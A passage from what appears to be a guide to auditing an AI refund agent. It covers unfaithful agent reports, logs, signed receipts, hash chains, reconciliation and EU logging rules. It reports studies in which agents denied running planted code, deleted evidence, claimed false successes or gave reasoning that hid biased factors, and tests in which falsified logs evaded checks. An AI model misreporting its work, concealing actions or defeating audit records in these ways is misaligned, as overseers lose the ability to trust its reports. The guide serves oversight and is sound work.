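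Omissions are harder to catch, because the reader has no statement to check. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes trials in which agents could end up running planted code disguised as a normal software module. They ran it in 62 trials, and in 46 of these the agent noted a risk at some point. Only 13 final reports mentioned the security issue, and some of those falsely denied that the code had run. One agent deleted the file that the planted code had left behind. The researchers could still tell what had happened from separate file system logs.

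### Stated reasons are testimony too

The refund agent may attach a reason to each decision, such as "Refused: the photo shows wear, not damage." Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Both are the model's own account of how it reached the decision, and may leave out the factor that decided the outcome. They look like better evidence than a bare report of success because a reader can follow the argument.

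Researchers can test an agent's written reasoning by changing one detail of a case. If the decision changes and the reasoning never cites the detail, the reasoning is incomplete. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated this test for hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models. One loan experiment varied a sentence about the applicant's religion and left the finances alone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, the reasoning cited religion only 12.4 per cent of the time. In one pair of applications with identical figures, the model treated the level of debt as disqualifying in the first and acceptable in the second.

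These effects are small, and a difference of a few points would be impossible to see in any single decision. But they are relevant to the refund agent, which judges customers' written requests. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that the formality of an applicant's writing swayed models. The agent's refusals could all sound sensible for a month and still hide a tendency to refuse people who write badly.

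In other experiments, researchers plant a hint at the answer in the question and check whether the model mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes such a test on 12 reasoning models, scored by keyword search. Acknowledgements of the hint appeared in the models' working notes 87.5 per cent of the time, but in the answers shown to the user only 28.6 per cent. An auditor who can get the working notes should therefore prefer them to the explanation in the final answer, though the notes can also be incomplete.

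Some evidence supports trusting an agent's written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that this reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although the test used only one kind of hint. So reasoning about a complicated order with several partial refunds may reflect how the agent got its answer. A one-line verdict on a photograph gives less reason for confidence, because the model may not need to write anything to reach it.

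An agent's reasoning can be accurate and still not support the decision that follows it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), agents playing poker nearly always carried out the decision they had stated, but that decision often did not follow from their stated inputs and rules. Confident prose doesn't help a reader tell whether the reasoning supports the decision. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that when an agent's goal conflicts with its safety rules, its explanations remain fluent but reveal less about why it made its decision.

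For closeout, though, the auditor is signing off the decision, and a refusal can be right under R-4 whatever caused it. She can use the stated reason as a list of facts to check. If it mentions wear, she looks at the photograph. But she cannot count a persuasive reason as proof that the refusal was correct.

### What reports are good for

Reports are still useful. Yang and colleagues found no unfaithful claim in 273 of their 435 reports (63%). A report also gives the auditor a specific order, amount and action to look up, which is much faster than searching a log with no starting point.

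An agent's admissions of failure deserve more weight than its reports of success. In Advani's AppWorld data, the two designs recorded failure 454 times, and all 454 runs had failed. If the refund agent writes that it could not open a photograph, the auditor should examine that decision early.

The wording of reports can also help to rank cases. Advani trained a simple program on the text of the tau2-bench runs to recognise false success. The 10 per cent of runs it flagged as most suspicious included 72 per cent of the false successes, though half of the flagged runs were false alarms. It did much worse when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, so a retailer would need its own labelled examples. AI judges, language models asked to assess the run, were far worse at recognising false success.

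Yang and colleagues got better results by checking reports claim by claim. Their tool, FaithDetector, uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out each checkable claim in a report, compare it with the record of the run and give a verdict with the evidence for it. In one case an agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but FaithDetector found that the code used a "Load more" button. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, the tool scored 93.06 per cent on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The same model scored 80.42 per cent when they simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims.

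FaithDetector caught 86.98 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93 per cent of its alarms were correct. That is good enough for deciding what to examine first, but it missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels may share some of its errors. Its accuracy also depends on the run records. If the harness never recorded a payment, or recorded one that did not happen, FaithDetector has no better source to check the report against.

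The evidence supports using the agent's report at closeout to decide what to test, but not as proof that a test has been passed. If the refund agent writes that it paid a $90 refund, the auditor looks for the payment in the processor's record. If the payment is there, the record alone supports the entry. If the agent reports that it paid a $350 refund without approval, she immediately checks the grant log. If the agent's sentence is the only evidence that a manager approved the refund, she cannot call claim 2 supported, however confidently the sentence is worded.

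## What logs and receipts must capture, and what a signature proves

Suppose that five months after closeout, the retailer in the hypothetical case suspects a group of customers of faking damage claims and wants to re-examine a $240 refund for an espresso machine. By then the manager who approved the refund has left, the team has rewritten the agent's prompt, and the provider has retired the model. A reviewer can only work with the records that the retailer's and other companies' systems stored on the day of the refund.

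Some of the evidence will be in ordinary logs, and some may be in receipts. A receipt is a signed record of one action or decision, made when it happened. Either kind of record may lack a field the reviewer needs, or someone may have changed it.

### The fields one decision needs

The table shows a receipt for the $240 refund, with invented values. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file or a piece of text.

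| Field | Question it answers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What did the customer ask for? | Full refund on order 58213, "arrived with a cracked tank" |
| Inputs seen | What information reached the agent? | Order record as returned at 10:31; hashes of two photographs, stored separately |
| Model | Which model decided? | Model M, snapshot 12, with its settings |
| Prompt | What instructions did it have? | Refund prompt 31, with a hash of the text |
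| Tools | Which tools could it use, and in what form? | Order lookup 1.9; payment tool 2.4 |
| Policy | Which rules applied? | R-4, version 2, with a hash of the text |
| Action, with full arguments | What exactly did the agent do? | Approved; pay $240.00 to the original card for order 58213 |
| Authority relied on | Who allowed it? | Grant G-417, for order 58213 and $240.00 |
| Result | What answer came back? | Processor accepted the request, reference P-90331 |
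| Time | In what order did things happen? | Grant 10:05:12; payment call 10:32:07; answer 10:32:08 (UTC, 14th of the month) |
| Shared identifier | Which entries elsewhere concern this decision? | Case 7731, also sent to the processor and the grant log |
| Previous hash | Which receipt came before? | Hash of the preceding receipt |
| Signature | Who issued this record, and has anyone changed it? | Harness key 3, covering every field above |

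The log should record the inputs that reached the model, which may differ from what the customer sent. A harness may shrink a photograph or cut a long email thread to save money. If a crack is visible in the original photograph but not in the smaller copy, a reviewer who sees only the original will misjudge why the agent decided as it did.

Version numbers need hashes beside them because a team can edit a prompt and forget to change its number. Empty fields are ambiguous. On a $90 refund, the authority field should read "none required under R-4", since a blank could also mean that the harness lost the grant's number.

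Readers can easily take the result field to prove more than it does. An earlier version of *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), a proposed format for such receipts, used the single phrase "real-world outcome". Reviewers found that this phrase combined three separate claims: that a named person authorised the action before it ran, that a downstream system reported something afterwards, and that the intended effect occurred. The processor's "accepted" is only a report, so the auditor has to check the payment record to learn whether the customer got the $240.

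The shared identifier lets her find that payment. Without it, she would have to match entries by amount and time, and two $240 refunds in the same minute could be impossible to tell apart. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that users, agents and outside services each write their own records. Every call would carry a trace identifier and a reference to the event that led to it, so that an auditor can join the records later. In the paper's example, a user asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent all handled the booking. If their records share no identifier, the user can't establish which agent made the mistake.

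### Replaying a record and re-running a model

With these fields, a reviewer can replay the decision. She goes through the stored steps in order, looks at the photographs the agent received, reads the policy in force at the time and examines the call the harness sent. Anyone who replays the same record sees the same events.

Re-running a decision means sending the stored prompt and inputs to the model again, which may produce a different answer. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, and small differences in the provider's hardware or software can change an answer even when the operator turns that randomness down. If the provider has retired the model, nobody can re-run the decision. If the re-run uses live tools, it may read an order record that has since changed, or pay the customer a second time.

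If the model refuses the $240 refund on a re-run, that therefore doesn't show that the original approval was wrong or that the record is false. Repeated re-runs can still show how close the decision was. If the same model approves the refund in 11 of 20 re-runs, a person should look at the photographs.

By contrast, a program that applies fixed rules, such as R-4's time limits, to the stored purchase date will give the same answer every time, as long as it uses the right version of R-4. Toraman leaves this kind of policy replay out of his format, so a valid receipt may not contain enough information to repeat the check.

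### Hashes and chains

SHA-256 is a hash function that turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing even one comma gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The retailer can therefore keep a photograph in one system and its hash in the receipt, and show months later that the photograph is the one the agent received.

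In a hash chain, each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it. A toy version with small numbers shows how this works. Suppose the log holds three refunds, and the program computes each fingerprint as follows:

fingerprint = remainder of (31 × previous fingerprint + amount) ÷ 997

The first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses 7 in its place.

| Entry | Original amount | Original fingerprint | Amount after an edit | Fingerprint recomputed after the edit |
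|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | 307 | $90 | 307 |
| 2 | $240 | 784 | $190 | 734 |
| 3 | $60 | 436 | $60 | 880 |

Suppose someone changes the second refund from $240 to $190, which would bring it under the $200 approval limit. If only the amount is changed, the log still contains the original fingerprint, 784. An auditor who recomputes it gets 734 and knows that somebody altered the entry. If the person who changed the amount also changes the fingerprint to 734, the third entry's fingerprint no longer matches.

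But the program that writes the log can recompute the fingerprints after an edit. It replaces 784 and 436 with 734 and 880, so every entry still agrees with the one before it. An auditor who has only the log will find nothing wrong. She can detect the change if she wrote down the final fingerprint, 436, before the edit, because it is now 880.

Deleting the last entry is even easier, because the first two still form a valid chain. Toraman points out this limit in his own format. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) states in its abstract that a verifier who holds only the records and the signer's public key can detect the deletion or modification of any earlier receipt. This is true if someone without the signing key alters or deletes a receipt in the middle of the chain, but not if the signer rewrites the chain or if receipts are missing from its end.

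The toy formula also shows why the choice of hash function matters. A refund of $1,237 would give the second entry the same fingerprint as $240, because the two amounts differ by 997. Nobody knows how to find two different entries with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

### Signatures, Merkle trees and checkpoints

A digital signature uses two keys. The signer signs the record with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. An outsider who breaks into the retailer's storage and changes $240 to $190 can recompute the hashes but can't sign the new entries without the private key. The harness that wrote the log has that key, so it can rewrite the chain and sign it again.

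A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one entry without reading the rest. With four receipts, a program hashes each one, combines the hashes of receipts 1 and 2, combines those of 3 and 4, and then combines the two results into a single hash called the root. To show that receipt 3 belongs in the tree, the retailer supplies that receipt, the hash of receipt 4 and the combined hash of 1 and 2. The auditor recomputes the root and compares it with the one she already has. To check the espresso machine receipt among the refund agent's 12,000 decisions, she would need at most 14 hashes, because 14 doublings are enough for 16,384 receipts, and she would not see any other customer's data.

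These measures constrain the writer of the log only if someone else holds the root. The retailer might send the auditor a checkpoint every night, which is a signed copy of the root and the number of entries. The writer then can't alter or drop entries the checkpoint covers without the auditor noticing, but it can still rewrite entries added since. The refund agent makes about 400 decisions a day, so the records of up to about 400 decisions are open to change at any time.

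A dishonest log operator could also give the auditor one version of the history and the retailer another, which Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) call equivocation in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. In their architecture, SCITT, a transparency service adds signed statements to an append-only log and returns a signed proof that each one is there. They call that proof a receipt too, although it concerns the statement's place in the log. Toraman notes that checking this proof offline does not rule out equivocation. Ruling it out also requires proofs that each version of the log extends the last, and someone to monitor them. Some logs have independent witnesses sign the root for this purpose.

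None of these techniques prevents the writer from recording something false. If the harness recorded $190 when the agent paid $240, every hash and signature would still be valid, and in one test a false record's hash chain did verify. In the SCITT design, the transparency service can register statements without reading them, and issuers may encrypt them. A valid signature proves that whoever held the key issued the record and that nobody has changed it since. Toraman expressly excludes any claim that the agent was right or that its inputs were true.

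*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) tests a system from Wang's company that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead, needs review or must stop, and then records the outcome. When Wang removed the part that protects the records' integrity, in a benchmark of 96 runs, the proofs became unstable but the decisions did not change. This is modest evidence, because the benchmark is the company's own and much of it is undisclosed. The result is consistent with the mathematics, which suggests that signing makes a record harder to alter but does not change the quality of the decision.

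The second version of Toraman's format has stricter rules than the first, so a newer verifier may reject a signed receipt that an older one accepted. The retailer should store each receipt's format version and keep a copy of the program that checks that version.

### Receipts signed by the agent's runtime

Signing a receipt takes the least overhead inside the harness, which *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) calls the runtime. In this design, the model outputs a tool call and the runtime executes it. The runtime then writes a receipt with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, some extracted facts and the time, and signs it with a key that the model can't access. When the model answers the user, it cites a receipt for each factual claim, and another program checks the claim against the receipt. If the model reports five emails from Alice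 and the receipt lists three, the program flags the claim.

Such a receipt is good evidence against an agent that invents a tool call, because the model cannot produce a valid receipt. Basu reports that, on a benchmark of 1,800 responses, the system caught 94.2 per cent of references to calls that never happened and 87.6 per cent of wrong counts, and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. He created the errors by editing correct responses, for example by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". Errors that agents make on their own may be harder to match to a field in the receipt.

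The design assumes that the operator is honest. The retailer's team runs the runtime and holds the key, so a team member or an intruder with access to the key could sign a receipt for a payment that never happened. Basu uses an HMAC, a code created and checked with the same secret key. If the retailer gives the auditor that key so that she can check the receipts, she could forge them too, and neither could prove to a court which of them signed a given receipt. A signature with separate private and public keys avoids this second problem.

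An auditor should also check which fields a signature covers. Basu describes the result count as protected, but his printed formula includes only the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. If the software follows the formula, someone without the key could change the count from 3 to 5 and the signature would still verify. The output's hash would reveal the change only if someone had kept the output.

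### Receipts signed by a gateway

A gateway is a separate program between the agent and its tools. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a system that can run as a gateway. The system intercepts each action before it runs, compares it with policy and earlier events in the session, and then allows, blocks, changes or postpones it, or asks for further approval. It records the action, its context, the decision and the outcome in a receipt. Errico assumes that malicious text in a document or email may have taken over the agent's software, so the control sits outside it.

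For the $240 refund, a gateway receipt would show that the gateway received the payment request with these arguments and allowed it. A bug in the harness could not alter the receipt. The drawback is that every call then depends on another program. The delay should be tolerable, judging by Nian and colleagues' tests of Aegis, which works similarly.

The value of a gateway's record depends on where the gateway attaches. Wang rates a gateway as giving moderate control, less than code built into the agent's software but more than an observer that receives records only after the event. He also wants each approval record to show whether the system could have held the action back. Otherwise, an approval imported by an observer may look the same as one required before a payment could proceed.

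If the retailer runs the gateway, its staff can still forge or delete receipts, which is a milder form of the runtime design's weakness. *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a proposal before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, assigns signing to the governance platform that runs the log. It argues correctly that an agent therefore cannot forge its own audit trail, but if the retailer owns the platform, an auditor still has to trust the retailer. The agent may also bypass the gateway, for example by finding the processor's password in a file and calling the payment service directly, and the gateway will then have no receipt.

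### Receipts signed by the service that receives the call

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which the service receiving a call signs the record of it, rather than the caller. The agent presents an authorisation token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The service carries out the request, writes a receipt, encrypts it with that key, signs it with its own private key and posts it to a public log. The owner later searches the log with a hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

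If the payment processor used Sello, the retailer's team could not forge its receipt for the $240 refund, even with complete control of the agent and the harness. The receipt would not show the amount unless the processor added it as an extra field, because by default it contains only hashes of what the agent sent and what the service returned. The auditor would hash the arguments in the agent's log and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. If the log had $190 where the agent had asked for $240, the hashes would differ.

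Receipts require little computing time or storage. Figuera measured a median of about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one, and each receipt is 467 bytes. At his rate for checking receipts in bulk, a program could verify the receipts for the month's 9,000 refunds in about three seconds. He ran these tests on his own laptop with a mock log, so his figures exclude the time it takes to send a receipt to a real log.

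The protocol has several weaknesses, most of which Figuera sets out himself:

- A service can sign only for calls it receives, so the processor would issue no receipts for refusals.
- A dishonest service can sign a false receipt together with the operator. Receipts from other services involved in the same action might expose it, but a simple refund may involve only one.
- A log operator can return ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten will verify. To rule this out, the owner has to download the whole log, use several independent logs, or get a signed statement that the results are complete.
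- The owner needs to know which public key belongs to which service. Sello uses a list signed by a single operator, which Figuera regards as a stopgap.

Someone who steals a service's key could also backdate false receipts to before the theft. Sello therefore uses the time the log added the receipt and ignores the time the service wrote in it.

The largest obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. He suggests that regulators might require receipts, that payment networks might make settlement depend on them, or that customers might pay more for services that issue them, but none of this has happened. Kühlewind and Birkholz also acknowledge that their architecture can't help when a service refuses to record what happened, or when all the parties collude.

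The table compares how the three designs would handle some events in the refund case.

| Event | Runtime receipt | Gateway receipt, gateway run by the retailer | Processor's receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports a payment it never requested | None exists, which exposes the report | None exists, which exposes the report | None exists, which exposes the report |
| Retailer's staff rewrite the record later | Not visible without an outside checkpoint | Not visible without an outside checkpoint | Staff cannot forge the processor's signature |
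| The agent calls the processor directly | Probably none | None | Exists |
| The agent refuses a refund | Exists only if the runtime also records decisions that use no tool | Exists only if refusals pass through the gateway | None |

The retailer depends on its own systems for evidence of refusals, so it should have the harness write a receipt for each one and send checkpoints outside the company. For payments, it doesn't have to wait for Sello, because the payment record the auditor gets directly from the processor already has most of the independence of a receiver's receipt. That record lacks a signature she could show to third parties, and probably a hash of the agent's full request.

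### The competing drafts

There is no agreed format for agent receipts. The IETF has finished two of the general building blocks, but neither is specific to AI agents. The SCITT architecture was published as a standards-track document in June 2026, and its use cases are limited to software supply chains. The companion document covers the format of proofs, and slides from an IETF meeting (2026) give its date as 30 June.

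The agent formats are Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and which expire after six months unless their authors renew them. Every draft carries a standard notice that it should be cited only as work in progress. Toraman's and Sahu's drafts both date from August 2026 and expire in February 2027. In March, Sharif (2026) proposed *Agent Audit Trail*, a logging format with hash chains and optional signatures, and revised it on 19 August. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), also updated in August, covers decisions about whether an agent may use a tool. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a format for records of agents' conversations, dates from February and listed 29 August as its expiry date.

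An attempt to bring this work together has stalled for now. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked for a meeting to form an IETF working group that would define common audit records and a way to pass identifiers between systems. The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026. The architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz, revised on 7 September, remains an individual draft with no formal standing.

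A vendor that advertises an "IETF receipt format" may therefore mean a document that one person uploaded. The retailer would be safer to first decide which fields to record, then choose a format that it can convert later.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act contains the best-known duties to keep logs, which apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to automatically record events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring its operation throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system.

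These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amending law had moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Shop refunds are not on the list, so the refund agent is probably outside all three articles even after those dates. Other laws, such as those on accounts or consumer rights, may still require the retailer to keep some of the same records.

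The three articles do not mention hash chains, signatures or receipts. Sharif presents his format as addressing the Act's requirements, and Figuera describes Sello as a natural way to satisfy Articles 12 and 26. Either might help a company comply, but an ordinary log could also meet a duty to record events. Figuera acknowledges that no rule currently requires a service to issue a receipt.

Technical standards may eventually give the duties more detail. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging for AI systems, went out for comment as a draft international standard in 2025. The European text, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The "prEN" marks it as a draft, so a company that claims to comply with it is relying on wording that may still change. Even a finished European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only after the European Commission publishes a reference to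 it in the EU's Official Journal.

The six-month minimum is a poor guide to how long the retailer needs its records. A review five months after closeout may concern a decision made six months before the review, and in many countries customers have years to bring a claim.

### Keeping enough without keeping everything

Ideally, a reviewer re-examining any of the month's decisions would have every input in full. But if those inputs were stored, a data breach could expose 12,000 customers' complaints, addresses and order histories, along with photographs that may show the inside of their homes.

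Hashes allow a compromise. Kühlewind and Birkholz want future formats to let a signed record carry only a hash of a conversation, while the operator keeps the conversation elsewhere under its own controls. The retailer could do the same with photographs. If it later deletes one, the receipts and their chain remain valid, but nobody can check that decision any more, because a hash can't show whether the tank was cracked.

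Hashing an amount also doesn't keep it secret when there are few possible amounts. There are only 100,000 amounts from one cent to $1,000, and a laptop can hash them all in a moment to find the match. The harness can prevent this by adding a long random value to the amount before hashing it, and storing that value with the protected data.

Records in Sello's public log are encrypted, but anyone can still read which service signed each receipt and a reference derived from the agent's token, so an observer could count one agent's calls to the payment processor. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the trace identifiers auditors need also let services link a person's activity across companies. They suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting the identifier so that only the auditor can read it. The first option is better for customers, but it requires the auditor to have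 a protected table linking the identifiers.

Sello's receipts are encrypted, and an owner who loses the private key can never read the old ones again. The retailer therefore has to keep the key safe for as long as it needs the records. Nobody can remove entries from an append-only log, so a retailer that wants to delete the records can instead destroy the only key, which makes the entries unreadable.

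Of the retailer's 12,000 decisions, 9,600 depend on checkable facts, and for these the order fields and the policy version are usually enough. The other 2,400 are judgement decisions, which need the photographs and messages the agent saw, with access limited to the people who review them. The retailer can keep the small receipts for longer and delete the photographs once the time for disputes has passed. It should keep every photograph until closeout, because a missing one can still count as an error in the auditor's sample.

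## Finding actions that the log left out or made up

The refund agent's log can pass every integrity check and still lack a payment. A hash chain with a checkpoint held by someone else can establish the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed its entries. It can't establish completeness, because an action that was never logged has no entry to hash.

Advice on agent logs often concerns integrity. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations that deploy agents to configure tamper-evidence and log protection, which protect entries already in the log.

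Nian and colleagues use two measures to separate missing entries from incomplete ones. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and record fidelity is whether each entry has enough fields to reconstruct the action. An auditor can judge fidelity by reading the log, but to calculate coverage she needs a count of relevant actions from another source, because the log may omit some.

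### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that the agent's own log can't support a claim about every action. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether every refund above $200 had a grant. She has a complete grant log, but her only list of refunds is the agent's log, which shows 600 large refunds, each with a grant. Two histories fit these records:

- The agent paid those 600 refunds and no other large ones, so the claim is true.
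- The agent also paid a $350 refund without a grant, and the harness never logged it, so the claim is false.

The log, its hashes, its signatures and any checkpoint the auditor holds are identical in both histories, so any rule she applies to these records will give the same verdict in both. A rule that is never wrong, which Zhao calls a sound rule, can only return "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

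The same reasoning applies whenever the agent could have committed one more violation without changing any independent record. Better analysis of the log would not help, because the log is the same in both histories. The payment processor's record does differ, with 600 large refunds in one history and 601 in the other.

Zhao's proof assumes that the agent and the team that runs it may leave out an action but never record one that did not happen. It also assumes that independent writers accurately record everything that passes through them, that the team can't alter or forge those records, and that an approval logged under someone's account came from that person.

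Zhao's least realistic assumption is that nobody invents entries, since agents do report payments they never made. Without this assumption, an auditor still can't prove from the log that it is complete, because allowing invented entries only adds to the histories that fit the log. But it becomes harder to establish findings against the agent. Under Zhao's assumptions, an unapproved refund that appears only in the agent's log is enough to contradict the claim. If the entry might be invented, the auditor has to confirm the payment with the processor before she reports a breach.

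The proof also concerns rules that never make a mistake, whereas an auditor who gives reasonable assurance accepts a small risk of one. She might reasonably rely on harnesses' logs if harnesses almost never dropped or invented entries, so the rate of these errors matters.

### False records with valid hash chains

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, mostly for coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They found that in all sixteen, only the harness (the software that runs the agent) writes the record. Only three keep an append-only audit log, and the harness writes that too. A language model read the code and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. Neither it nor a model from a second vendor found a framework whose record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The survey excludes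 products whose source code is not public, such as Claude Code.

The group then tested whether a hash chain would expose a false record. They added one to aider, a coding harness, and modified aider to falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left the model's first reply out of the log. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, which said that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, so it exposed none of the false records.

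SWE-agent, another widely used coding harness, produced incomplete records without any tampering. It rejects replies that contain several tool calls or an unsupported argument, then prompts the model to try again. It does not save the rejected reply or the rejection. With GPT-5.5, the saved records omitted 37 of 412 tool calls (9 per cent), affecting 19 of 28 runs.

SWE-agent had refused at least 35 of those 37 calls, so the records mostly hid actions that the model had attempted but not carried out. Such attempts can still matter to an auditor, who would want to know if the refund agent had tried to pay a customer $2,000 and the harness had rejected the call because of a formatting error. Commercial products have had gaps in their records too. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains that in August 2025, Microsoft's audit records could omit the name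 of a file that its Copilot assistant had used. The fault has since been fixed.

Among 365 unaltered records, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from one harness, SWE-agent. An auditor may therefore encounter few such faults, depending on which harness she uses. But SWE-agent's faulty records looked complete and orderly, so she can't tell from the log alone whether her harness has this problem.

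### What a careful reader notices

The group tested how much a reader could detect by giving records of programming tasks to three AI models and a panel of people. Each record came with the output of the failing test and the final change to the code. The models correctly named the fault that the agent had been asked to fix in 91, 81 and 74 per cent of runs. None exceeded 17 per cent when given only the final code, so the records were useful.

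Readers did much worse at noticing changes to a record. Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and removed, changed or invented one item in each copy. Each reader saw one version at a time and had to decide whether someone had altered it.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
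| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five of the clean records. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered records from clean ones. When it flags a record, the odds that the record was altered rise about tenfold, but when it doesn't, they fall only by roughly half. A reader's failure to find anything wrong with a log therefore adds little to the case for signing off.

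The group revised its method of making alterations until a model that saw both versions side by side could not reliably tell which one had been altered. Readers might catch clumsier changes more often.

Missing entries were especially hard to notice. The group showed two of the models the records from the aider test and asked directly whether each record was faithful to the run. Claude Sonnet 5 doubted 7 of the 14 records that lacked a reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro doubted 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Claude flagged all 14 records with an invented paragraph, so asking directly can help detect invented text.

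### A second record outside the harness

Dai and colleagues propose a ledger written by a separate process that the harness does not control. It holds every message between the harness and the model, every program that the agent's work starts and every file that changes. A simple program then compares the ledger with the harness's record. This finds items that the harness left out, which appear only in the ledger, and items that somebody invented or changed, which appear only in the record.

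For the main test, the group fixed the rules of comparison before it ran three harnesses 84 times with GPT-5.5. It then made altered copies of 66 of the records. The comparison detected 64 of the altered copies: all 19 with invented items, 16 of the 17 with changed items and 29 of the 30 with omissions. The search for invented or changed items raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. The search for omissions flagged 15 of the unaltered records, but in each case SWE-agent had dropped a call.

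A comparison that raises no false alarms might be too lax. To rule this out, the group compared 199 clean records with the ledgers of other runs, and the program flagged every one. The auditor of the refund agent can run a similar check by matching the month's log against the previous month's payments. If most entries still match, her matching rule is too loose.

An earlier test illustrates why a team should set its exceptions before it sees the mismatches. The comparison exposed 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions that the group had named in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger of messages lacks it. After the group added exceptions, only one clean record was still flagged. The additions were reasonable, but a team that writes exceptions after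 seeing the mismatches could excuse real faults in the same way.

In the hardest case, the researchers changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the record. The ledger of messages then contained the same false result, so comparing it with the record exposed nothing. The ledger of programs still had the test's exit code, which showed that the test had failed. The researchers used this code to detect the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred, and it raised no alarm on 14 honest runs. For the refund agent, messages to and from the model show what the harness sent the model about a payment, but only the payment processor's record shows whether the customer was paid.

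### What a deployed system may lack

In the main test, the harness ran in a sandbox, a closed environment that it could connect out of only through the program that logged its messages. No other connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. A deployed refund agent may have several ways to reach the processor, and people may use the same account as the agent.

The coding agents also did nearly all their work inside the sandbox, where the ledger could record activity by programs and changes to files, but a refund takes effect at another company. The retailer could build the same kind of ledger to record each outgoing payment request, but it would not show whether the money arrived.

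Whoever runs the sandbox could rewrite the ledger, and the group assumed that the operator was honest. The model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the main test matched the ledger exactly, but the group had fetched them within 24 hours. When it later tested two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, so an auditor who arrives at the end of the month should not count on getting the provider's copies.

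The experiments covered five coding harnesses on tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not hold for a month of refunds. The laboratory had to build its second writer, but the retailer already has one in the payment processor, which records every refund it pays in a log that the retailer's team can't edit.

### Matching the log against the payments

Reconciliation is the matching of two records entry by entry, in both directions. The auditor can do it in four steps.

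1. **Choose the independent record.** Every action of the relevant kind must reach it, and neither the agent nor its team may control it. For refunds to a card, the processor's record qualifies. If the agent can also issue store credit, she needs a separate record for that, because the processor will never see it.
2. **Match on a shared identifier.** The case number that the harness sends with each payment is best. The amounts must agree too, and each payment may match only one approval.
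3. **Search both ways.** She looks for a payment behind each logged approval, then for a logged approval behind each payment.
4. **Explain each residue.** For every entry left without a partner, she finds out what happened, using a record other than the one that raised the question.

The rule that each payment may match only one approval closes a gap that Dai and colleagues found in their own program. They gave a model the rules of comparison and asked it to add false entries that the program would miss. All 65 attempts with new wording failed, but all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the program checked only whether the sentence occurred in the ledger. A revised rule, which let each ledger item support only one entry in most cases, caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.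 Similarly, if the auditor checks only whether a payment has an approval somewhere in the log, a second payment of the same refund will pass.

Financial auditors also have to consider unmatched items. PCAOB amendments specify what an auditor should consider when investigating items found in tests of details, which are checks of individual entries (Federal Register, 2024).

### The month's unmatched refunds

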